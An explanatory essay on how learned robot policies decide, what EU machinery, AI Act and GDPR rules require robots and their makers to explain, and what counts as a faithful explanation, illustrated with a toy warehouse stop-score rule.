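# Explaining the decisions of learning robots: what can be required, and what survives when the system changes itself

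## How a learned robot decides, and who asks it why

A learned robot moves according to a function fitted to data during training. An older industrial robot follows instructions that an engineer wrote. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that writing such instructions for a single task often took weeks or months on site. Learned robots now do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that builds models for robots, and two firms that use them report that these models fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and pack customers' orders in American warehouses.

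People who work near a learned robot will sometimes want to know why it acted as it did, especially after an accident, and European law has begun to support them. An engineer could look up the instruction behind an older robot's action, but nobody writes such instructions for a learned robot.

### From sensors to movement

Roboticists use the term "policy" for the function that determines what a robot does next. *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, a Construction Physics explainer for general readers, describes a policy as a mapping from the robot's state, sensor data and instructions to a set of actions.

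A policy can be tiny. Suppose a warehouse robot that has to stop near workers computes a score from three inputs, each from 0 to 1: how close the worker is, how fast the robot is going, and whether its camera has detected a high-visibility vest (1 if so, 0 if not).

stop score = 0.5 × closeness + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × vest seen

The robot stops when the score is 0.58 or more. If closeness is 0.8, speed is 0.5 and the robot sees a vest, the score is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.75, so it stops. Without the vest, and with everything else unchanged, the score is 0.55 and the robot drives on.

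The three multipliers and the threshold determine all of this behaviour. These four numbers are the policy's parameters, and a real policy has billions of them. This policy is unsuitable for running a warehouse. It is useful only because anyone can check with pencil and paper whether an explanation of it is true, which is very hard to do for a real policy.

In a real policy the inputs are much rawer. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The input oₜ consists of the camera images, the instruction in words, and the robot's readings of its own joints at time t. None of these inputs is "closeness", so if the network uses anything like it, it has to work it out from pixels. The output Aₜ is a chunk of future actions, a short run of movements that the policy produces in one go.

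Some facts that are easy to miss in the notation make a robot's actions harder to explain. The vertical bar means that the policy assigns probabilities to actions and the robot then draws one, so two runs from an identical scene can end differently. If the robot stops, part of the reason may be that it happened to draw that action. With chunking, the computation that produced the stop can happen slightly before the stop itself. Most of these policies, according to Kadam and Parsa, use only information from the current moment. For such a robot, nearly hitting someone a minute earlier cannot be the reason for any action, however sensible that explanation sounds.

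### Where the numbers come from

Most robot policies start with imitation. People demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the parameters until the policy's output resembles what the people did. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, notes that this method, also called behavioural cloning, requires no defined reward and reduces risky experimenting by the robot. For the toy robot, imitation would mean recording thousands of moments in which a human driver either stopped or kept going, then adjusting the four numbers until the formula stops the robot where the driver stopped. For π0, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, people collected about 10,000 hours of robot data.

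Training does not use the driver's reasons. Perhaps she stopped because she heard a forklift, and the worker in view happened to be wearing a vest. Training would then wrongly link the vest to stopping, and the mistake would not be visible in the finished numbers.

Small errors also compound in a policy learned by imitation, and at best it performs as well as its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π*0.6*. Their remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training favours the actions that led to better outcomes. The robot loses one point for each time step, nothing more if it succeeds at the end, and a large number of points if it fails. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Training uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as good or poor, and the policy learns from all the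 recordings with the marks attached. In use, the robot runs with the mark set to "good".

On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. But the score only rates performance and doesn't include reasons. Because each step loses a point, the score favours whatever finishes the job sooner. If a warehouse trained its robots on deliveries per hour, with a penalty for collisions, the robots would end up passing people at a typical distance that nobody had chosen.

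Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for one robot or one job. If the toy robot moved to a warehouse with narrower aisles, training could start from its old four numbers and adjust them slightly to fit new recordings. Kadam and Parsa report one case in which a fine-tuning recipe raised an open model's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 76.5% to 97.1%. Fine-tuning also means that the company whose name is on the robot may not have done most of its model's training.

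### Models that take instructions and write plans

Most large policies of the past three years are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained on robot data to produce movements. Google's RT-2 introduced the term in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers set out photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although Swift did not appear in its robot data.

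RT-2's predecessor had 35 million parameters, and the largest RT-2 had 55 billion. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion. Many of these recent models divide the work between parts of the network. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes this division in π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1, where one part processes the images and the instruction, and another generates the continuous movements.

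Some VLAs also write a reasoning trace before they act, which sets out what the model is about to do and sometimes why. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the instruction is to put both the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The model writes a plan for the whole task, then what it has finished, then what comes next (picking up the soup), and only then generates movements. It learned to do this from recorded demonstrations that another model, Google's Gemini, had labelled with plans, which the researchers then checked by hand.

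A robot's written trace can look like an explanation of its action without matching what it does. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the text names the soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese.

### Why the makers cannot read it

The main obstacle to explaining a VLA's decisions is that no single parameter stands for anything a person could name, whereas the 0.2 in the toy rule is how much a vest counts. This is true even of π0.5, whose parameters are public and can be downloaded and inspected by anyone.

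The same goes for the numbers the network computes as it runs. Each layer turns its input into a long list of values, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains why people can't make sense of the list by reading it. Almost every value is non-zero at almost every moment. The network represents far more quantities than a layer has values, so each quantity is spread over many values, and each value mixes fragments of many quantities. Researchers call this superposition. If the network registers a vest at all, it would be as a faint pattern across many values that also carry traces of the shelving and the floor.

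Watching the robot does not show why it acted as it did, either. Ahmed and colleagues describe a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Either the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong, or the estimate was right and the policy closed the gripper too early. The two errors look identical on video. The warehouse robot that drives on past a worker poses the same problem. It may have overestimated its distance from the worker, or it may have estimated the distance correctly and given it too little weight. An engineer would repair these faults differently.

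The internal workings of robot policies are harder to study than those of chatbots. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, note that a robot policy's output is movement, which can't be read like a sentence, and that testing a hypothesis about the network's internal workings requires expensive runs of the robot. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little work of this kind on robots. That has begun to change, and Ahmed and colleagues cite seven such studies of vision-language-action models from 2025 and 2026.

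Companies hedge by surrounding the learned policy with software that people can read. Nomagic, a Polish-American maker of warehouse robots, put a VLA to work for a Swiss online retailer in 2026 and says that this roughly halved how often its robots got stuck and needed a person. It concedes that the model does not reach 99.9% success by itself. Kahn reports that Nomagic's older, conventional software acts as a "harness" that catches errors and enforces safety. A law firm's overview on the legal site Mondaq also recommends, in general terms, putting speed limits and protective stops in a separate layer that the AI cannot override.

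So when a real robot halts near a worker, a few lines of ordinary code rather than the learned policy may have stopped it, and in that case the reason is easy to find. But such code covers only situations the engineers anticipated, and Nomagic expects better models to make parts of the harness unnecessary over time.

### Frozen and self-updating robots

Everything so far assumes that the parameters don't change while somebody studies them. In a frozen system, they change only when the maker issues a new version. The order-packing robots that run on Physical Intelligence's models appear to work this way. One of them packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in for the rest, and the data from those interventions goes into the next version of the model. Nvidia's GR00T line has gone through four releases the same way, from N1 to N1.7. A frozen system can change a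 great deal between versions, but each version has a name, and an engineer can rerun an old one.

A self-modifying system changes its own parameters or code while in use. *SOP* (2026), a paper from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a fleet that comes close to this, if the robots and their shared training server count as one system. As the robots work, they send the server their experience and any corrections from human supervisors. The server trains continuously and sends new parameters back, typically within seconds to tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new parameters at a safe point, such as between attempts at a task, so no recorded attempt mixes two policies. The fleet improved markedly within hours.

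Suppose a robot from such a fleet fails to stop at 10:14. Its parameters may have changed by 10:16. If they have and nobody kept a copy of the old ones, the person asking why it didn't stop can't examine the policy it was running, because that policy no longer exists.

### Who asks

The warehouse operator is the first to ask why. Her robot has stopped, orders are piling up, and she needs to know whether she can safely restart it and whether it will stop in the same place again. An explanation such as "A worker in a vest is standing close by" is enough if it is true and arrives within seconds. The Mondaq overview adds that one person may have to watch many machines and may come to trust them too readily.

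The injured worker, the man without the vest whose score was 0.55, asks why the robot did not stop. He needs an explanation of the fault that will hold up in a dispute with a company that has the parameters and the logs, neither of which he has. The revised EU product liability rules help him somewhat, because a court may presume a defect when the technology makes proving one excessively difficult.

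To reconstruct what happened, the accident investigator needs the inputs at that moment, the exact parameters in force, and a record of whether the policy or the safety software was in control. She can then rerun the toy rule and get 0.55 herself, instead of having to choose between explanations she can't check.

A regulator cares less about that one afternoon. He has to judge how the robot behaves across all the situations it may meet, preferably before it meets them. In the toy rule, two lines of arithmetic show that at speed 0.5 the robot stops for a worker in a vest once closeness reaches 0.46, but for a worker without one only at 0.86. No explanation of the first stop, at 0.75, would have revealed this alarming difference. The regulator also needs to know whether the system he approved is still the one running.

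An answer that satisfies the operator may therefore be useless to the investigator, even for the toy rule. Real robots are harder to explain, and they raise three questions: what people can learn from the available explanations, how much requiring explanations reduces performance, and whether an explanation that is correct today will still be correct after the robot's next update.

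## What the rules ask a robot to explain

European law contains several duties that come close to a right to know why a robot acted as it did. One requires certain robots to announce what they are about to do. Others require a record of how the robot decided, or a way for people to step in and correct it. In a few cases, a company has to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. These rules are fairly useful to operators and regulators, but they offer very little to someone like the injured worker.

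In a 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament held that people should always be able to get the rationale behind an AI-aided decision that substantially affects someone's life. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that records everything they do and the logic behind their decisions. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for legislation that would cover the next 10 to 15 years of robotics and AI. The Commission responded by proposing the AI Act and updating some existing laws, including the one on machinery. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes this response as piecemeal and considers it a limited and conservative version of what the Parliament had in mind.

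### Announcing the next move

The European Union's updated machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is usually called the Machinery Regulation and applies from 20 January 2027. Mahler notes that it does not rely on the word "robot". But "machinery" means, roughly, a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, so practically every robot counts unless the law excludes it.

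Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which lists the health and safety requirements manufacturers must meet, is the closest the Machinery Regulation comes to making a robot give reasons. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and ...", to operators in a comprehensible manner.

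In the toy warehouse, a screen on the robot that reads "Stopping: worker close ahead" would probably be enough. The manufacturer wouldn't have to show the score of 0.75, the threshold or the three multipliers.

Point 1.1.6 is about ergonomics. It aims to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and its other principles include leaving people enough room to move their limbs and not letting the machine set the pace of work. Lawmakers were presumably concerned that an unpredictable machine is stressful to work beside. The provision is poorly suited to the different purpose of finding out who was at fault after an accident. One of the neighbouring principles also limits how much a robot should explain. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and an operator would need to concentrate that long to follow a running commentary for a whole shift.

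The duty to communicate plans covers only operators, whom the Machinery Regulation defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A cleaner who wipes the robot's cameras is therefore an operator, but a picker who works in the same aisle and never touches the robot is not. While the picker is in the danger zone he is an "exposed person", and 1.1.6(g) requires only that the robot respond to people "adequately and appropriately". The man without the vest was at best an exposed person, though he had more at stake in the robot's plans than its operator did. Mahler sees some sense in the distinction, because people who oversee a robot need more detail than passers-by and may have a direct interface to its control system. He adds that "operator" is an odd word for someone working with a machine that runs without human control, and that other settings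 may call for further roles, such as patients and their families.

The phrase "planned actions" also limits the duty to future actions. The robot has to announce that it will stop, but 1.1.6(g) doesn't require anyone to explain afterwards why it failed to stop. Many learned policies have no plan beyond their current chunk of movements, so the manufacturer would have to add a component that states or predicts the later ones. The written plans that some VLAs produce are an obvious candidate.

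The provision also does not expressly require the stated reason to be the real one. Wu and colleagues' robot that wrote about soup and then took the cream cheese would still fail, because it announced the wrong action. The case is harder when a robot announces the right action but gives a misleading reason, as when the toy robot displays "Stopping: worker close ahead". At that distance and speed, it stops only because the worker is wearing a vest, but an operator who reads the screen will conclude that it stops for anyone that close. The message is comprehensible and would be difficult to fault under 1.1.6(g).

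Manufacturers can also narrow the duty by relying on the words "where relevant" and on the general principles at the start of Annex III. Under those principles, a requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and a manufacturer that cannot meet an objective because of the state of the art must approach it as far as possible. The maker of a VLA could argue that truly explaining why a network of several billion parameters made a decision is beyond the state of the art, but it would still have to give the operator a reliable account of what the robot did.

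The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear which robots the duty covers. Mahler infers that machine learning could be what makes the behaviour evolve. A narrow reading covers only robots that go on learning in use, like AgiBot's fleet, and excludes an order-packing robot whose learned behaviour no longer changes. A broad reading also includes behaviour learned before release. The narrow reading would exempt most robots now at work that rely on learned behaviour, even though freezing that behaviour does not make it easier to understand.

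Mahler thinks such questions are too detailed and, for now, too technical for legislation, and is content to leave them to technical standards. That is reasonable, but it gives the drafters of those standards much power. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standard will largely settle what "why" means in practice.

The requirement could be much more precise, as IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, shows. It sets testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, levels 1 and 2 call for documentation and training material. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it has just done something, which 1.1.6(g) does not cover. At level 4 the user can ask what the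 robot would do in a given situation. An operator could ask what the toy robot would do if the same worker took off his vest, and would learn that it would drive on. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer could write one of its levels into a contract.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover every robot. Article 2 excludes weapons, machines specially built for military or police purposes, and most cars, aircraft and ships. It also excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, including some of the robots on which researchers test explanation methods. Household appliances for domestic use are excluded if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The laundry-folding robot in a San Francisco laundromat would therefore probably be covered if it were used in a laundromat in Lyon, but a similar machine sold to families might not be.

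### Keeping a record

Point 1.2.1 of the same annex deals with control systems. For self-evolving machines, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" and to ensure that the data last for one year after collection. (A separate log, of interventions and safety software versions, runs for five years.)

For the toy robot, a complete record of one decision would be eight numbers: the three inputs, the four parameters and the resulting score. For a VLA, it would include every raw input, billions of parameters and the random draw that selected the action. The Regulation doesn't specify how much of this counts as data on the decision-making process. A manufacturer could take that phrase to mean the complete record, or a single line recording that the protective stop did not trigger.

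The duty also covers only software that performs a safety function, meaning one that removes or reduces a risk. Some companies, such as Nomagic, surround a learned policy with conventional code. If that code handles safety, the duty covers it, but the learned policy's decisions may go unrecorded. Those decisions are much harder to reconstruct after the event than the behavior of code an engineer can read, so a careful manufacturer would record both.

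Access to the data is also limited. They are kept "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms to the law, and under this provision only a national authority can demand them, by making a reasoned request. Mahler notes that the data would also help establish who is liable for an accident, and that other laws might force their disclosure. The revised product liability rules are the most likely to do so. But an injured worker would have to act quickly, because a company can delete the record after a year and still comply with 1.2.1.

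Mahler also compares this duty with the one in the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log "events" automatically over their lifetime and the logs to be kept for at least six months. A log of events may not include "data on the decision-making process". It might show that the robot was moving at 10:14 and stationary at 10:15, but contain nothing about the score. If the data are personal, as images of workers' faces would be, data protection law also limits how long a company may keep them.

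Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has had to carry an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash. For cars that can keep their lane without the driver, UN Regulation No 157 requires a second recorder, which logs when the system switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Together, the recorders can establish whether the person or the system was driving. They aren't meant to show why the system did or didn't brake. On paper, the machinery rule is therefore more demanding than the rules for cars.

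### Correction and oversight

Point 1.2.1 also requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine "at all times" to keep it safe. An engineer can stop a robot with a working button and no explanation, but to correct its future behaviour, the engineer has to know whether the robot misjudged the distance or gave it too little weight. The Machinery Regulation requires that the correction be possible and leaves the diagnosis to the manufacturer.

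Autonomous mobile robots must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start them or move them to a safe place. Mahler notes that the rules don't settle when or how a person must actually supervise.

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and oversight measures and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

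Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act. From 27 July 2026, it moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists other EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to Section A products alongside the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and the product law has to contain the equivalent requirements itself.

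The title of the Commission's proposal names only the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation law, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Machinery Regulation was a late addition, included in the text that the Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026.

The reason given in the European Union's Omnibus is that two overlapping laws would burden machine makers, who need a simpler framework. To preserve the level of protection, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14 and the articles on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must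 apply by 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, a manufacturer that follows recognised standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

The move causes no delay by itself, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. But while Articles 13 and 14 already exist, the machinery version still has to be written. The Commission can't simply copy the articles, because Article 13 is addressed to deployers and the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "deployer". The two laws also define "operator" differently. In the machinery rules, it means the person who runs or cleans the robot. In the AI Act, it means a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

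Workers may lose some protection under this change. Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out duties for deployers, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 26 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and it is not among the articles that the Commission has to reflect. This is because the Machinery Regulation regulates the people who make and sell machines far more than those who use them. The case for the change is that machine makers now have one set of requirements to meet, but workers have lost the right to be told about the machines in advance unless national law provides it, which the Machinery Regulation permits.

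Even the new requirements will probably not cover many learned robots. They will apply only to AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, and only where the machinery rules require assessment by an independent body. According to Mahler, that assessment covers self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. An emergency stop that relies on machine learning would qualify, but a policy that packs orders and runs inside a conventional safety layer might well not. The European Union's Omnibus also clarifies that AI intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience does not fulfil a safety function, although a component whose failure would endanger people can still count as a safety component.

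### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it was never likely to help someone hit by a robot. As worded in *Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*, it lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and migration control. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

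Article 86 does not cover a robot's failure to brake, because no deployer has made a decision based on the robot's output and braking is not on the list. It can apply to a robot only through other software that the robot runs. If a warehouse used its robots' cameras to rate how fast each picker works and dismissed the slowest, a dismissed picker could ask for an explanation, just as she could if the cameras were fixed to the ceiling.

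The right's starting date is hard to determine. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual written before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86*, an online edition of the provision, places it in Chapter IX. The right has therefore formally applied since that date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, and until then a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover.

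Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reads this exception as referring mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

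The fullest judicial account of what such information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. An Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to more information, and another then had to determine exactly what the agency had to tell her.

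An expert appointed by that second court wanted the agency to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges in which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people can't effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula isn't concise or intelligible enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that in a case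 like this one, it could be enough to tell the woman how far different data about her would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

For the toy robot, the Court's suggestion would produce something like "You were not wearing a vest. With one, your score would have been 0.75 instead of 0.55, and the robot would have stopped." This explanation is short and easy to understand, and it gives the injured worker a good argument. It is also much more useful to him than the screen's "worker close ahead" was to the operator.

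A stated reason has to be comprehensible under the Machinery Regulation, but the phrase "actually applied" means that under the GDPR it also has to match what the system did. The credit agency's "equal weighting" could not explain the result that counted against the customer, and the Court held that the agency had to account for the discrepancy. If a system is complex, a robot maker can appeal to the state of the art under the Machinery Regulation, but a company that uses an unreadable network to make decisions covered by the GDPR still has to explain them.

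The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. An investigator who wanted a robot maker's parameters would welcome a similar procedure, but the judgment gives her no right to one.

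The judgment covers few robot decisions. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the explanation concerns the use of that person's data. The GDPR's own examples are automatic refusals of credit and automated recruitment. A gripper that closes short of a bowl makes no decision about a person. The robot that drives past a worker is a stronger case, because no human reviewed what it did and a collision would certainly affect him. But its score used only his distance from the robot, his vest and the robot's speed, and none of these need identify him. A court would have to interpret the provision very broadly to cover a failure to brake. The right is more likely to cover a security robot that compares faces with a list and turns someone away from a building.

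| Duty | Who benefits | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions (Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6(g)) | Operators | What the robot will do and why, where relevant | 20 January 2027 |
| Record safety decisions (Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1) | National authorities, on reasoned request | Data on how safety software decided, for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| Allow correction (Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1) | People near the machine, indirectly | A means of keeping the machine safe at all times | 20 January 2027 |
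| Transparency and oversight (new machinery rules reflecting AI Act Articles 13 and 14) | Those who use and oversee machinery with high-risk AI | Help with interpreting output, and the means to intervene; exact wording still open | By 2 August 2028 |
| Explain the role of AI in a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | People affected by a decision that relies on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026; high-risk classification from 2 December 2027 |
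| Disclose the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | People significantly affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | 25 May 2018 |
| Record crash data (EU vehicle rules) | Accident researchers | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | July 2024 for all new cars |
| Meet a transparency level (IEEE 7001-2021) | Users, the public, certifiers, investigators, legal experts | Anything from documentation to answers on request | Voluntary |

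## What counts as an explanation of a robot's decision

The Machinery Regulation requires some robots to communicate "why" they are about to act, but it doesn't define what counts as an answer. Philosophers and psychologists have worked on that question for much longer than lawmakers. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications and takes an explanation to be a causal answer to a why-question. This is the everyday sense of the word. The philosopher Andrés Páez argues that "explainability", as AI researchers use the word, bears little resemblance to explanation in science.

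For the toy robot, "It stopped because the worker was wearing a vest" is an explanation, even though it leaves out most of what happened. Without the vest, the score would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.55, below the threshold of 0.58, and the robot would not have stopped.

### What a robot may supply instead

People can easily mistake several other things for an explanation, including a prediction. An operator who has watched the robot for a month may know that it always stops at the end of aisle 4 after lunch. She can plan around this without knowing that it stops because the afternoon pickers there wear vests. Conversely, if she knows that a vest caused one stop, she still can't predict what the robot will do in the next aisle when she can't see who is standing there.

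A justification gives grounds for accepting what the robot did. As Miller uses the term, it need not describe how the system actually reached its decision. The warehouse's safety manager could justify the stop by pointing out that a worker was close and that a lost minute matters less than a broken leg. That argument would hold even if a loose cable had stopped the robot. An explanation can also be true without justifying the decision. The robot drove past the man without the vest because his score was 0.55, but that does not make driving past him acceptable.

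A record contains what the robot sensed and what it commanded, such as "closeness 0.8, speed 0.5, vest 1, stop". A rule that stops the robot for anyone wearing a vest would have produced the same line, and so would a rule that stops it whenever closeness exceeds 0.7. The records of safety decisions that the Machinery Regulation requires may therefore provide only the raw material for an explanation.

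A description of the mechanism shows how the policy turns any inputs into an action. For the toy robot, the mechanism is the three multipliers and the threshold. The description doesn't show what the inputs were at a given moment, or whether giving a vest that much weight is acceptable. Anyone who has both the mechanism and the record can work out an explanation for the toy robot by hand, but for a VLA the two together contain billions of numbers. Miller argues that showing someone a chain of causes doesn't explain anything, because for most AI models a layperson can't interpret the chain, however well the designers present it.

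### Why this and not that

According to Miller, when people ask why something happened, they almost always want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually because they expected the alternative. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. The asker often leaves the foil unstated, although the right answer depends on it.

Suppose the robot stops for a worker in a vest at 11:00 and the operator asks why. If she is comparing him with a worker without a vest, whom the robot passed a minute earlier when he was equally close, the answer is the vest. If she is comparing 11:00 with 10:30, when the robot passed the same man in the same vest at the same speed, the answer is that he was further away then, with a closeness of 0.3 and a score of 0.50. Both answers are true, but neither answers the other question. A screen that reads "Stopping: worker close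 ahead" doesn't explain why the robot stopped for one worker and not the other, because both were close.

The foil also saves work, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies this to a program that schedules hospital nurses. When a user questions a decision, the program works out what would have followed from the alternative and which written rules it would have broken. An understaffed shift adds five penalty points plus one for each missing nurse, and splitting a nurse's days off adds three. The explanation is the penalty that the program avoided. A robot trained by imitation has no such list of penalties, so someone has to find the difference by experiment.

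In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of robots that explain themselves, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) use a three-level ladder of causal reasoning. Recognising patterns is at the bottom, and predicting the effects of an action is in the middle. Answering "Why did I do this instead of that?" is at the top because the robot has to imagine having acted differently. The review places today's robots clearly at the bottom level.

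Sometimes a robot stops in one case and not in another only because of the random draw that selected its action. Miller reports that people find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause, so "it stops in 97% of such cases" will not satisfy someone who asks why it didn't stop this time.

People also expect an explanation to give only one or two of an event's practically endless causes. Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Hanson on a fatal road accident, which a physician would attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. All three are right, and each picks the cause that matters to their work.

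People's choice of cause also depends on who broke a rule. In one experiment that Miller describes, a professor and an administrative assistant each take one pen from a cupboard, leaving none, although only assistants are allowed to take them. Participants rated how far each action caused the shortage, and scored the professor's more than three times as high as the assistant's. Similarly, if the warehouse requires vests, people will tend to blame the injured worker's missing vest and overlook a robot that drives at anyone without one. The formula doesn't single out the vest, because the robot would also have stopped if he had stood slightly closer or if it had been going slightly faster.

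Finally, Miller treats explanation as a kind of conversation, in which a good answer depends on what the asker already knows. An operator who can see the worker doesn't need to be told that he is close, but an investigator who arrives a week later does.

### One stop, the whole policy and its history

An explanation of one decision may not apply to the next. The vest made the difference at 11:00, but with closeness at 0.95 and the same speed, the robot would have scored 0.625 without the vest and stopped anyway. A regulator needs an explanation of the whole policy, for example that a vest adds as much to the score as an extra 0.4 of closeness. This is always true in the toy rule because the rule is a simple sum. In a VLA, a vest might matter a lot in dim light and not at all in daylight, so a short statement about the whole policy will probably have exceptions.

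Why a robot acted as it did is a separate question from how it learned to act that way. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture "spider" because the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had that label. This second answer explains what the program learned rather than why it labeled this picture as it did. Similarly, the warehouse robot stopped because of the vest, but it learned to respond to vests because the driver stopped for a forklift while a worker in a vest happened to be in view.

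The psychologist Bertram Malle separates a person's reasons for acting from the background that produced those reasons, such as culture or personality. Miller counts whatever an artificial agent optimises as part of this background. If a company trains its robots on deliveries per hour, that history helps explain why they pass people closely, though it would not appear in any camera image or log from the aisle. The distinction matters for repairs because the operator can hand out more vests, but only someone who can retrain the policy can stop it from relying on vests.

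### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software, argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the computer arrived at it.

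Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the system well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps its users isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust it and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the software reached its answer.

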